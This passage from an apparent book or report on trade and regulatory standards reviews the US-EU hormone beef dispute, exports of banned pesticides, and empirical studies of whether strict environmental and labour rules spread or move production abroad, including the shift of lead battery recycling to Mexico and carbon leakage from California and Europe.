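That loss was small compared with American cattle farming, which earned more than $30 billion a year. Suppose going without hormones costs $50 an animal. Applying the European standard to 25 million cattle would then cost $1.25 billion a year, more than ten times the trade the arbitrators thought the ban had blocked. Even an exporter that wanted access to Europe would have had little reason to support an American ban.

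Farmers can also raise separate herds. Since 1999 the US Department of Agriculture has run a programme that approves farms and feedlots for hormone-free cattle and tracks the animals to slaughter. A few producers pay the extra cost and sell to Europe, while the rest keep using hormones. Tracking is necessary partly because cattle produce some of the same hormones naturally, which makes tests on the meat hard to interpret.

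The two sides eventually settled the dispute on this basis. In 2009 the EU agreed to admit more high-quality beef from untreated cattle without tariffs, and the United States began to lift its retaliatory tariffs. A 2019 agreement reserved a growing share of that quota for American producers, rising to 35,000 tonnes a year. The European rule thus changed how some American farmers raise cattle, but only those who sell to Europe.

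Electronics makers faced the opposite costs from American beef producers. Their factories use shared components and high-speed production lines, so making a separate version for Europe is expensive, while lead-free solder adds little to the price of a phone. Cattle are already kept in separate herds, so producers can raise some without hormones for Europe, but giving up hormones entirely would raise the cost of every animal. Europe also bought a much larger share of the world's electronics than of American beef.

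### Banned pesticides made for export

When the EU bans a pesticide, the manufacturer can stop selling it to European farmers and sell the same product elsewhere, without making a second version. Paraquat, a weedkiller that can kill a person who swallows a small amount, lost its EU approval in 2007, but Syngenta continued to make it in Huddersfield, England, for farmers outside the EU.

In 2018, companies in the EU, which then included Britain, planned to export more than 81,000 tonnes of pesticides containing substances banned on European farms. Paraquat made up the largest share. The Swiss campaign group Public Eye and Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, published these figures in 2020, drawing on official export notices. The notices record planned shipments, so actual deliveries may have differed.

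EU law requires exporters of many such chemicals to notify the importing country and sometimes to obtain its consent. This leaves the decision to the government whose farmers will use the pesticide. That government may reasonably weigh the risks differently if its farmers face different pests or have fewer alternatives, but it may lack the staff to check how they use the product.

Making the pesticide and using it harm different people. A European ban on using it protects European farm workers and wildlife even if the factory stays open. Stopping production for export would mostly protect people abroad, while European workers and owners would bear the cost. Companies could also move production, as they could with steel.

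Some governments have nevertheless restricted these exports. France banned the manufacture and export of certain pesticides from 2022, but its rule initially covered only finished products, so companies could still ship some of the active ingredients separately. The European Commission promised in 2020 to stop exports of hazardous chemicals banned in the EU, but five years later it had not proposed a general ban.

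The EU limits pesticide residues on imported food, so foreign growers have a reason to use less of a pesticide banned there on crops meant for Europe. They can still use it on other fields. A weedkiller sprayed between rows of fruit trees may also leave almost nothing on the fruit, so an export shipment can pass the European test even though the workers who sprayed the orchard breathed in the chemical.

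## Comparisons of the standards governments adopted

To find out whether trade usually spreads standards, researchers compare many countries. They record when each government adopted a rule, or how strict the rule was, and test whether governments acted differently if their exporters sold to strict markets or competed with rivals under lax rules. Researchers can learn little about motives from these comparisons, because an adoption date doesn't show whether a minister acted to help carmakers or to protect people from exhaust fumes.

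### Exhaust limits outside the richest countries

Saikawa recorded whether and when each of 129 countries first adopted exhaust limits roughly as strict as Japan's 1976 limits, America's 1981 limits or the EU's first "Euro" standard of 1992. By 2009, 67 countries had such limits, 36 of them developing countries. Her statistical tests stop in 2000, when the total was 46, so they leave out nearly a third of the adopters.

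She measured direct export pressure by the share of a country's car exports that went to countries with limits. Other things equal, a country that sent all its car exports to such markets had about six times the odds of adopting limits in the following year as a country that sent none. Among developing countries alone, the odds were nearly nine times as high. A ten-point difference in the share, say between 20 and 30 per cent, raised the odds by about 20 per cent. Adoption happened in only about one of every hundred country-years, so even a sixfold increase in the odds left it unlikely in any given year.

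Indirect export pressure comes from rival exporters. Saikawa expected carmakers that had small shares of only a few foreign markets to fit catalytic converters to stand out from competitors, and then to ask for emission limits at home. To measure this pressure, she squared a country's share of each foreign market's car imports and added the squares. As she predicted, countries with low totals were more likely to adopt limits. But a country that exports almost no cars also has a low total, and it has few foreign sales to lose, so her result on indirect pressure is harder to interpret than the one on direct pressure.

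Countries were also more likely to adopt limits if they were richer, belonged to more environmental organisations or if many other countries had already adopted them. Governments may therefore have been learning from one another as well as responding to exporters. Saikawa found no effect of domestic pollution, but she had to estimate pollution using carbon dioxide emissions from transport, which are a poor measure of smog in a particular city. The histories of Japan, Germany and India suggest that dirty air did matter.

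Perkins and Neumayer scored the strictness of each developing country's limits from 0, for no limits or weak ones, to 4, for limits equivalent to the Euro 4 standard. To measure export pressure, they multiplied the value of a country's exports of cars and parts to each destination by that destination's score, which could reach 5, and added up the results. For example, a country that sells $3 billion of cars to a market with a score of 5 and $1 billion to a market with a score of 0 gets 15 points. A country that sells only $200 million to the first market gets 1 point.

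In 2008, developing countries with more export pressure had stricter limits. An increase of one standard deviation in this pressure, a measure of how widely countries differ, raised the odds of having a standard one step stricter by 90.2 per cent. A country with a 20 per cent chance of reaching a given level would then have a chance of about 32 per cent. The estimate covers 112 of the 147 countries in the sample, because the others lacked data on the number of cars in use. Overall openness to trade made no measurable difference, which fits Vogel's view that the strictness of a country's customers matters more than how much it trades.

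A similar increase in foreign investment in the car industry raised the odds by 44.7 per cent, but this result was no longer statistically significant once Perkins and Neumayer accounted for overall openness to trade and investment. It also disappeared in a tougher test that followed countries from 1993 to 2008 and compared each with itself in other years. The effect of exports held in both tests. The second test is weak evidence against an effect of investment, because the investment figures had many gaps that the researchers had filled with zeros. It does not rule out Saikawa and Urpelainen's argument that foreign carmakers explain China's limits.

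The export result does not show that carmakers lobbied for the limits. Perkins and Neumayer acknowledge that governments might tighten standards on their own initiative to help exporters, or copy the countries they sell to. Treaties may also explain some cases. Turkey exports many cars to the EU, but its customs union with the EU also obliges it to adopt European technical rules. The sample is also not limited to poor countries, since South Korea, one of the world's largest car exporters, is not on the list of excluded rich countries.

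Saikawa also tested whether adopting limits helped countries sell more cars. In general, exporters with limits sold about twice as much to countries that also had limits as to countries that did not. Vogel's account predicts that the importing country's limits should matter for developing exporters too, but they made no clear difference. Saikawa suggests that poorer countries gained by showing other developing countries that they could build cars with catalytic converters. Export growth may also have come first and made governments more willing to adopt limits.

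### Power-plant limits and imported technology

Limits on emissions from power stations are process standards, like those on steelworks. Lovely and Popp (2008), in *Trade, Technology, and the Environment*, recorded when 45 countries first limited sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from coal-fired plants. They estimated what made a country without limits more likely to adopt them in a given year.

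Countries that adopted limits after 1980 were generally much poorer at the time than the pioneers had been when they adopted theirs. The pioneers' rules had led companies to develop pollution controls, which later adopters could buy. Lovely and Popp measured this progress by counting patents on the relevant equipment. They found that developing countries more open to trade adopted limits earlier, apparently because they could obtain the equipment more easily. They reached the same conclusion about access to technology in the journal version (Lovely and Popp 2011).

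But openness also gave producers more reason to oppose the limits. Suppose a limit raises electricity prices, adding $10 to the cost of each machine a factory builds. If the factory's government allows free imports and the world price is fixed, the factory must absorb the whole $10. If an import quota lets it raise its price by $6, it loses only $4 and has less reason to lobby against the limit. A country large enough to influence world prices can pass part of the cost to foreign customers. The study's results fit this reasoning, since protected and large economies were more likely to adopt limits, other things equal.

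Power plants are a favourable case for process standards. In Lovely and Popp's model, countries do not trade electricity, so a plant cannot lose customers to a dirtier one abroad. The cost of a standard affects foreign trade only through the factories that use the electricity. The study therefore does not refute Scharpf's claim about steel, where foreign mills compete directly with domestic ones. It does show something his argument leaves out, which is that a process standard can spread because companies sell the equipment needed to meet it abroad.

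### Labour rights and the choice of competitors

Many early studies measured competition by dividing a country's trade by the size of its economy. The political scientists Xun Cao and Aseem Prakash, whose study of trade competition and pollution covered 1980 to 2003, objected that this ratio measures how much a country depends on trade but not which countries threaten its sales. To detect a race, researchers must identify a country's competitors and see what they do.

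Studies of labour rights have reached conflicting conclusions partly because they define the relevant countries differently. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) looked at the countries that bought each developing country's exports. They found a California effect from 1986 to 2002, in which developing countries that exported to countries with strong legal protection for unions tended to have stronger labour laws themselves. The link was weaker for how governments and employers treated unions in practice. Market access alone is a hard way to explain this result, because importing countries generally could not refuse goods on the grounds that the factory had no union.

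Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) found that a country's labour standards tended to be weaker when standards were weaker in countries that might compete with it for foreign investment. The link was stronger for enforcement of labour standards than for the laws themselves. They weighted the other countries by features such as economic size, but these weights do not show that two countries compete for the same factories.

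Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, tested export competition more directly. They treated countries with more similar exports as closer competitors, and gave more weight to competitors that exported more. China's treatment of unions was therefore weighted more heavily for Cambodia than Cambodia's was for China. Their two datasets on union rights in practice covered 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and 144 countries from 1994 to 2010.

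Their main test covered only the years in which a country's competitors had, on the whole, let union rights deteriorate. If there was a race to the bottom, the country's own union rights should have deteriorated too. The estimated effect was close to zero in one data set and slightly in the opposite direction in the other, and neither estimate was statistically significant. Union rights had worsened in many countries during these decades, but export competition did not appear to explain the decline.

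Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also looked for regulatory chill, in which governments hold back because they fear their competitors. Such governments should become more willing to improve union rights when competitors improve theirs, but the two researchers found no such response. Their test is a clever way to look for laws that governments never passed, but it could miss a government that still fears its competitors after they improve union rights.

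The results depended somewhat on how finely the researchers sorted exports. With the broadest categories, which count wood products and steel as similar goods, one version of the test showed a weak link between a country's labour practices and its competitors'. The link did not appear with narrower categories, so some earlier evidence of a race may have come from comparing countries that did not really compete. Davies and Vadlamannati could still be right about competition for investment, however, because Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi did not test it. Their data also cover the freedom to organise and bargain, which may affect costs differently from wages or safety rules.

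### Enforcement by American states

American states offer a closer comparison because they share a currency, a national market and many federal laws. They enforce much of federal environmental law themselves, so a state that wants to attract factories can enforce it leniently without changing any rule.

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. He tested whether each state responded to enforcement in the states it competed with for investment. In a race to the bottom, a state would cut its inspections if its rivals carried out fewer than it did, but would not add inspections if they carried out more. Konisky found clear evidence that states responded to one another, but not in this one-sided way.

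A year earlier, Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, had found the lopsided pattern in the enforcement of surface-mining rules. States adjusted their enforcement towards that of regional competitors when their own was stricter, but not when it was laxer. The industry may explain the difference. Buyers can easily replace one state's coal with similar coal from another, and Scharpf expected the most pressure where a rule raises the cost of goods that buyers regard as the same. Konisky's study covered many industries, including some whose customers would not switch so easily.

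In *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* (2008), Konisky also used a survey of state environmental managers, and reports that they were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. A race to the bottom requires this sensitivity, but regulators may consider local employers without considering other states.

Some states have also passed "No More Stringent" laws, which bar their environmental agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods 2021) found that economic competition between states drove the spread of these laws. They are unusual evidence of regulatory chill because legislatures wrote their reluctance to exceed federal standards into law. We don't know how much stricter the agencies would have been without these laws, and some may never have planned to go beyond the federal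 minimum.

A state can neglect enforcement, but it can't lawfully permit more pollution than federal law allows. The lack of a general race to the bottom among the American states in these studies is therefore weak evidence of what independent countries would do without a common minimum.

### Product and process standards in the same countries

Most of these studies cover only one kind of standard, so differences between their results may come from their choice of countries, years or methods. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011), in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, avoided this problem by following 17 environmental limits in 24 countries from 1970 to 2005. The countries were mostly European but included the United States, Japan and Mexico. Six limits were product standards, such as the lead content of petrol, and eight were process standards, such as sulphur dioxide from large combustion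 plants. The other three, on motorway noise and recycling, had little to do with trade.

Of the 918 changes governments made to these limits, 865 introduced or tightened a limit and only 53 loosened one. The table totals the changes for each kind of standard.

| Kind of standard | Number of limits | Introduced or tightened | Loosened | Average number of upward changes per limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
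| Product | 6 | 550 | 19 | 92 |
| Process | 8 | 229 | 24 | 29 |
| Little effect on trade | 3 | 86 | 10 | 29 |

Both product and process standards became stricter, which contradicts the prediction of a general race to the bottom. But governments tightened product standards about three times as often. On average, each country tightened a product limit almost four times and a process limit little more than once. These counts include the introduction of a country's first limit, so many governments may have introduced a process standard and then left it unchanged.

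Process standards rose about as often as the three limits that have little effect on trade. If foreign competition had strongly held process standards back, one might expect them to have risen less often. The comparison is rough, because recycling targets and factory emissions raise different political and technical problems. The table also counts changes regardless of size, so one large cut in emissions counts for less than two small ones.

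Governments rarely loosened either kind of standard, and much of the loosening had little to do with competition. Of the 19 cases among product standards, 16 concerned nitrogen oxides from cars and reflected a change in how governments tested exhaust. Governments loosened product standards three other times in 35 years.

The governments loosened process standards 24 times, 23 of them for factories' discharges into water. Holzinger and Sommerer attribute most of these cases to Mexico and eastern Europe. Many eastern European governments had very strict limits that they did not implement, and in the 1990s they replaced some of them with limits they considered realistic. This explanation is plausible, but the same governments were opening their economies to foreign competition at the time, and which reason mattered more cannot be determined from the number of changes.

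Holzinger and Sommerer then tested what predicted upward changes. Neither the amount of trade nor foreign investment had a significant effect on either kind of standard. Countries with fewer trade barriers tightened product standards more often, but this association weakened once the researchers accounted for factors such as income and EU membership. For process standards, the estimated effect of open markets was larger in that fuller test, but not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that governments tightened the two kinds of standard at different rates, but not that trade caused the difference.

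### International agreements as a rival explanation

EU law may explain much of the rise. Holzinger and Sommerer estimate that EU members introduced or tightened limits about 39 per cent more often than other countries, other things equal. Countries that joined international organisations and environmental agreements also made more upward changes, including to process standards. *What Drives the Upward Spiral in Environmental Policy?*, which uses data on the same 24 countries over the same years, reports a clear effect from international harmonisation and no effect from economic competition.

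An earlier project by researchers including Holzinger, Christoph Knill and Thomas Sommerer had produced similar evidence. They collected data on 40 environmental policies in the same countries up to 2000. *Fostering environmental policy convergence* (Knill and Holzinger, 2009) describes how the countries' laws became stricter and more alike over three decades. According to Holzinger and Sommerer, the project found that openness to trade could not explain the growing similarity. Perkins and Neumayer reply that such studies did not separate trade with strict countries from trade with lax ones, so they could easily have missed a California effect.

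Agreements and competition are also hard to separate because competition can lead to agreements. Holzinger and Sommerer argue that companies and governments may seek a common standard to avoid competing over standards. They call this a "race to Brussels" and compare the result to a cartel, except that members cannot cheat as easily because the law binds them all. On this view, the fear of competition can produce stricter rules if an institution can impose the same rule on everyone.

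The EU had common standards for all six product limits in the study but for only three of the eight process limits. This fits Scharpf's prediction that governments would agree more easily on products. The three common process standards covered sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and dust from large combustion plants. Across all 24 countries, governments loosened these limits only once in 120 changes. They loosened the five limits on water discharges, for which the EU had no common standard, 23 times in 133 changes.

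Most of the loosening took place in countries that did not yet belong to the EU, so this difference may not be due to EU law. Unrealistic water limits inherited from communist governments explain at least part of the loosening. A fairer comparison would follow the same countries before and after an EU rule began to apply to them.

Golub found that common process standards often put existing practice into law, so a new EU law did not necessarily improve protection much. The 1988 rules for combustion plants partly fit this description. According to Holzinger and Sommerer's data, seven of the eleven member states in their sample already limited sulphur dioxide from these plants in 1987, five limited nitrogen oxides and five limited dust. The EU rules still required states without these limits to introduce them.

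The 1988 rules also resembled Scharpf's proposal for different standards in rich and poor countries. West Germany had to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from its existing plants to 70 per cent below the 1980 level by 2003, while Greece, Ireland and Portugal could increase theirs. Golub's finding is therefore too simple for this case. Governments reached agreement by requiring less of the countries where a uniform limit would have been most expensive.

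Common rules can also prevent a race to the bottom that would otherwise have happened. Holzinger and Knill, in *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, argue that researchers may find no downward pressure because cooperation has counteracted it. Once an EU minimum is in force, no member can legally go below it, even if its industries object. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Competition, Cooperation and Communication*, add that governments copy policies and learn from one another, so similar laws may have several causes.

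The best evidence that trade spreads standards without an EU-style agreement comes from studies of exhaust limits. Perkins and Neumayer excluded EU members from the countries whose standards they tried to explain, and Saikawa controlled for EU membership. Both still found that governments were more likely to adopt limits when their carmakers exported to strict markets. No comparable study links importing countries' limits on steelworks to limits in the countries that sell them steel, and importing countries rarely made such limits a condition of sale in these years.

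### Whether poor countries are stuck at the bottom

Gareth Porter's claim that rapidly industrialising countries are "stuck at the bottom" is about both law and enforcement. If it means that poor countries don't pass strict rules, the adoption dates count against it. Thirty-six developing countries had adopted comprehensive exhaust limits by 2009, and many countries limited power-plant emissions at lower incomes than the pioneers had when they did so. But passing a law is weak evidence that factories follow it, as the unused limits in eastern Europe showed.

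Lovely and Popp noted in 2008 that most of China's power plants had controls for soot and dust, while only the newest controlled sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. China had regulated soot and dust first, so companies had installed equipment roughly in the order the rules required. This suggests the rules had some effect in practice, although a company can install equipment and then switch it off to save money.

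*Stuck In the Mud?* (1997), written for an OECD study of globalisation, suggests instead that without effective international cooperation, competition slows improvements in environmental policy. Unlike Porter's claim, this applies to rich countries too, and it could be true even if rules grow stricter every decade. Even 865 upward changes cannot refute it, because governments might have made more or larger changes if they had not feared foreign competitors.

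Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's test is more relevant to both claims because they measured practice in most of the world's countries and looked for regulatory chill as well as decline. They found neither, but they studied union rights, not pollution. A direct test of Porter's claim would compare how often inspectors in the same poor country visit exporting factories and factories that sell only at home, and what penalties they impose on each. If fear of foreign competition keeps enforcement weak, inspectors should be more lenient with the exporters.

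## Studies of whether strict factory rules move production elsewhere

To test whether governments are right to fear losing factories to places with laxer rules, economists have studied what firms do after a rule tightens.

### Why early studies found little effect

Most studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that environmental rules hardly affected where firms built their plants. According to Vogel and Kagan, strict countries and strict American states had no more trouble attracting investment than lax ones. Javorcik and Wei looked for pollution havens by studying individual firms' investments in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. They found no systematic evidence that firms in dirtier industries preferred countries with weak rules.

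The low cost of pollution control is part of the explanation. American manufacturers spend about half a per cent of their sales on it, according to figures in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2015). A factory with sales of $200 million would spend about $1 million, and slightly higher wages or longer shipping routes elsewhere could easily cost more. A firm that moves also loses its sunk costs, the money it spent on things it can neither take along nor sell, such as a blast furnace.

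Vogel and Kagan cite Debora Spar and David Yoffie, who expected multinational firms to weaken rules only when four requirements are met. The products or their main inputs must be much the same everywhere, conditions must differ a lot between countries, and both sunk costs and the costs of cross-border business must be low. Few industries meet all four requirements.

Many early studies also compared places in a single year, which can hide the effect of strict rules. Governments tend to apply strict rules where there is already a lot of industry, because the air there is dirty. Suppose one county has 20 factories and a strict rule, and another has 2 factories and no rule. If the rule drives 2 factories away, the strict county still has 18, and a researcher who compares the two counties might conclude that strict rules attract industry.

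Later researchers compared regulated plants with similar unregulated ones before and after a rule changed, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If employment at regulated plants falls from 100 to 90 while employment at unregulated plants rises from 100 to 105, the estimated effect of the rule is a loss of 15 jobs. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

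### American counties under stricter air rules

The US Clean Air Act was well suited to such a comparison. From the early 1970s it set national limits on carbon monoxide, ozone, sulphur dioxide and particulates in outdoor air. In counties that exceeded one of these limits, large polluters had to install advanced equipment when they expanded, and the state had to limit emissions from existing plants. In counties that met the limits, existing plants faced almost no federal control.

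Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, combined each county's status with 1.75 million plant records from the manufacturing censuses of 1967 to 1987. This let him compare polluting plants in strict counties with polluting plants elsewhere, with clean plants in the same county, and with themselves when the county's status was different. The comparison with clean plants helps separate the effects of the air rules from those of a recession. During the recession of 1980 to 1982, for example, Pittsburgh's county broke all four limits, and its factories cut back whether they polluted or not.

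Greenstone estimated that between 1972 and 1987, counties with strict rules lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, relative to other counties. The job losses equalled 3.4 per cent of manufacturing employment, but the plausible range is wide, from about 118,000 to 1,065,000 jobs. The plausible ranges for capital and output include no loss at all, so the jobs estimate is the firmest of the three.

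Steel plants suffered some of the clearest losses. In counties that exceeded the carbon monoxide limit, the rules cut employment at these plants by about 18 per cent over five years. The sulphur dioxide limit had no clear effect. Plants that stayed open throughout a five-year period also grew more slowly under strict rules, so closures and new plants choosing other counties do not explain all of the losses.

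The total overstates how many jobs the country lost. If 10 jobs move from a strict county with 100 jobs to a lax county with 100 jobs, the strict county ends up with 20 fewer jobs than the lax one, although no job has disappeared. Greenstone acknowledged that his method counts such moves twice and cannot show how many jobs went abroad. If every job had moved to another American county, the strict counties would have lost about 295,000 jobs and the country none. He doubted that every job had moved this way, because counties often went in and out of compliance and steel and paper mills have high sunk costs.

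Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, found a similar loss of about 500,000 jobs, but concluded that it happened only after 1978. Greenstone had used pollution monitor readings to infer which counties were under strict rules in 1972. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged whole regions at the time, so one dirty county could put all the other counties in the same state and region under the strict rules. Using the official decisions, Cropper and colleagues found no significant effect on the share of jobs in dirty industries between 1969 and 1976.

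In 1978 the EPA began to judge each county separately, and the number that failed the particulate limit fell from 2,069 to 433. Congress had also just made the rules for new and expanding plants much stricter. Cropper and colleagues point out that either change could explain why the effect appeared when it did. The first explanation matters for regulatory competition because a firm has few places to go when two-thirds of counties are under the strict rules, but can often move to a neighboring county when only one in seven is.

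### Battery recycling after the American lead limit

Moves between American counties are weak evidence about moves from rich countries to poor ones. Rema Hanna found that the Clean Air Act led American multinationals to invest more abroad, but not especially in developing countries. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) presents clearer evidence of production moving from a rich country to a poorer one, in the industry that melts down used car batteries to recover the lead.

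In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. Most of the American plants that exceeded the new limit were battery recyclers. Lead levels near the plants that exceeded it fell by 44 per cent relative to levels near other plants that emit lead. Of the 15 American recycling plants that operated in 2007, 10 were still open at the end of 2014, and one new plant had opened.

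Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly steady from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other inputs) grew much faster at Mexican recyclers than at other Mexican metal producers.

| Growth in value added | 2003–2008 | 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican battery recyclers | 62% | 243% |
| Other Mexican metal industries, average | 78% | −2% |

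The growth figures are based on few plants, since the Mexican census identified 11 recyclers in 2008 and 15 in 2013. But the exports, the American closures and the Mexican growth are all consistent with recycling moving to Mexico, and exports began to rise within months of the new limit.

The cost of the rule seems too low to explain such a large shift. One estimate put the cost of meeting the new limit at $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants combined. The industry produced about 1.1 million tonnes of lead a year before the change, so this comes to roughly $9 a tonne for a metal that often sells for around $2,000 a tonne. The estimate may have been too low for older plants, which are harder to clean up. If it was accurate, then even a small difference in cost can move production in an industry whose plants all make the same metal.

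Tanaka and colleagues then looked at babies born near the Mexican plants. Mexico did not systematically monitor lead in the air outside the capital, so they compared mothers who lived within two miles of a recycling plant with mothers who lived two to four miles away and gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. After 2009, the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kilograms rose by 2.0 percentage points near the plants, from 9.5 per cent.

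The whole increase came from hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly serve poorer families. The share there rose by 4.8 percentage points, from 12.8 per cent, and the average baby weighed 38.5 grams less. Tanaka and colleagues found no significant effect in private or other public hospitals. The ministry's hospital records, which go back to 2005, show no sign that birth outcomes near the plants were getting worse before the American rule changed.

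This is strong evidence that a rich country's process standard can harm people in a poorer one, but battery recycling is an unusual industry. Cleaning up is expensive for many of its plants, yet the batteries and the lead are easy to ship. Tanaka and colleagues cite research by Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier, who found that industries with high clean-up costs are usually harder to move. American recyclers also had few destinations, because the United States never ratified the Basel Convention on hazardous waste and had export agreements only with Canada and Mexico. In 2020 the World Bank wrote that strict rules had not caused "large relocations" to laxer countries. Battery recycling is an exception, but with only 15 American plants it is too small to refute that statement.

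### California's carbon cap and its car rules

In 2013 California capped greenhouse gas emissions from power stations and large industrial plants. A plant needs an allowance for every tonne it emits. The state gives some allowances away and auctions others, and firms can trade them. In the early years an allowance cost about $12.

*Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) followed 2,806 industrial plants belonging to 511 listed American firms from 2010 to 2015. It used figures from before California's emissions cap to identify financially constrained firms, which could not borrow easily. These firms cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33 per cent relative to their plants elsewhere. At their plants in other states, emissions rose by 29 per cent relative to plants owned by similar firms with no presence in California. Firms that could borrow easily made no detectable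 change to their emissions in either place.

The difference makes sense if some firms are short of money. Suppose running a Californian plant at full capacity returns 12 per cent on the money it ties up, and doing the same in Texas returns 10 per cent. The cap lowers the Californian return to 9 per cent. A firm that can borrow at 5 per cent runs both plants at full capacity before and after the cap. A firm with only enough money for one would choose California before the cap and Texas after it. Bartram and colleagues found that constrained firms had more spare capacity and moved production mainly to similar plants that were not fully used. These firms could therefore respond within months without building anything, so sunk costs were largely not an obstacle.

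The shift could raise a firm's total emissions. For example, if a constrained firm emits 1 million tonnes in California and 3 million elsewhere, a 33 per cent cut in California removes 330,000 tonnes, while a 29 per cent increase elsewhere adds 870,000. Bartram and colleagues estimate that constrained firms increased their total emissions by as much as 21 per cent. Relocation alone does not fully explain this, since a firm that only moved its output to similar plants would emit about as much as before. The estimates also depend on a small group of firms. Only 70 had plants both in California and in other states, and about half of those were constrained.

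Production can also shift when customers switch suppliers, even if no firm moves its own work. After 2013, suppliers with plants under the cap became more likely to lose customers, especially if they sold standard inputs that buyers could easily get from another supplier. Scharpf's argument about steel predicts this, since it requires only that customers can switch.

California's car rules had nearly the opposite result. Other states copied them, and a carmaker could not escape them by building in Texas. A manufacturer under the carbon cap, however, can make most goods in Texas and sell them in California without buying an allowance. The government, the voters and the large market are the same for both rules, so they can't explain the difference. The rules differ in whether a firm can avoid them and still keep its Californian customers.

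The contrast between product and process standards is less clear in the spread of laws, because governments can copy a process standard even when it moves some production elsewhere. Quebec linked its carbon market to California's in 2014, and Washington State started its own in 2023. Firms that had shifted production out of California had no reason to ask for a cap in the states that received it, so these laws probably spread through cooperation and imitation.

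### Falling pollution in industrial cities

If dirty industry were moving to poor countries to escape strict rules, and rich countries were relaxing their rules to keep it, pollution should rise in both. Wheeler (2001), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, tested this prediction with measurements of airborne dust from the United States, China, Mexico and Brazil. The last three together received nearly 60 per cent of foreign direct investment in developing countries in 1998.

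| Place | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 Chinese cities | Average dust, micrograms per cubic metre | From nearly 500 in 1987 to just over 300 in 1995 |
| Cubatão, Brazil | Particles under 10 micrometres, micrograms per cubic metre | From 180 in 1984 to about 80 in 1998 |
| Mexico City | Share of dust readings above the official limit | Rose in the early 1990s, then fell to record lows |
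| Los Angeles | Particles under 10 micrometres | Down 32% from 1988 to 1997 |

Wheeler argued that the race-to-the-bottom model is wrong about poor communities, which often punish polluters even where the state does not. In India, a paper mill responded to complaints by installing pollution controls and building a Hindu temple for its neighbours. Foreign firms were also often cleaner than local ones. In a 1995 audit of Indonesian factories, around 80 per cent of multinational plants fully complied with water pollution rules, compared with just over 30 per cent of domestic plants.

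These figures are evidence against a general collapse of standards, but they are a poor test of whether factories moved. Dust in a city comes from traffic, building sites and household stoves as well as factories, so the air can get cleaner while a dirty industry arrives. Wheeler also warned that communities cannot fight pollution they do not know about, and that sudden industrial growth could create pockets of severe pollution. Airborne lead from battery plants is invisible, and a citywide average for dust would not reveal it. The improvement also did not continue everywhere, as fine-particle pollution worsened in much of China in the early 2000s and fell sharply only after the government tightened controls in 2013.

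### American factories that cleaned up

American manufacturers emitted 60 per cent less of the most common air pollutants in 2008 than in 1990, even though they produced much more. They could have done this by switching to goods that cause less pollution to make and leaving the dirtier ones to foreign factories, or by making the same goods more cleanly. A country's total emissions don't show which happened. Suppose a country makes 50 units of steel, each causing 4 units of pollution, and 50 units of furniture, each causing 1.

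| | Steel made | Furniture made | Pollution per unit of steel | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 4 | 250 |
| Most steelmaking moves abroad | 10 | 90 | 4 | 130 |
| Steelworks clean up | 50 | 50 | 1.6 | 130 |

Shapiro and Walker separated the two explanations by tracking 1,440 products. They calculated how much pollution came from making each product, per dollar of output, in 1990, and then what emissions would have been in 2008 at the same rates. Nitrogen oxide emissions would have risen by 20 to 30 per cent, but they fell by almost 50 per cent. The mix of products had barely changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from making the same things with less pollution.

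Shapiro and Walker built a model of trade between the United States and the rest of the world to explain why American factory emissions fell. They expressed the overlapping American air rules as a single tax on pollution, which they estimate roughly doubled between 1990 and 2008. Stricter rules explain most of the fall in emissions. Growing foreign competition, including China's, would by itself have reduced nitrogen oxide emissions by only about 5 per cent.

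Unlike the model, the product figures do not depend on strong assumptions about how firms compete. They are also compatible with the studies that found relocation, because a factory that moves from a strict American county to a lax one leaves the national mix of products unchanged. Battery recycling did leave the country, but after 2008, and it is too small to affect the national total much. Strict rules can drive out a few mobile industries while most factories stay and cut their pollution.

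### Carbon leakage from Europe

Relocation is a particular concern for climate policy because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory releases it. Carbon leakage occurs when emissions fall in a place with a strict climate policy but rise elsewhere as a result. The EU has required large emitters to hold tradable allowances since 2005. Emissions from the electricity, heat and industrial plants in the system have fallen by 47 per cent, according to *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025). That fall would help the climate much less if the factories had moved elsewhere.

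The total alone cannot show whether they did. It includes power stations, which mostly serve nearby customers and cannot easily move abroad, so it is weak evidence about steel or cement. A firm may also move only its most carbon-intensive stages of production abroad and keep the rest in Europe.

California's experience may not apply to Europe. A firm can replace Californian output with output from Texas without crossing a border, paying a tariff or dealing with another currency. Moving production out of the EU system means crossing a border, and may also involve a tariff or another currency.

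European firms also had less reason to leave while carbon was cheap. The price of an allowance was below €10 for most of 2012 to 2017 and passed €50 in 2021. The EU gave free allowances to the industries it thought most likely to leave, a protection it is now replacing with a charge on imports. Low leakage in the cheap years would therefore not show what happens when firms pay the full price of carbon.

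### What governments did when production moved

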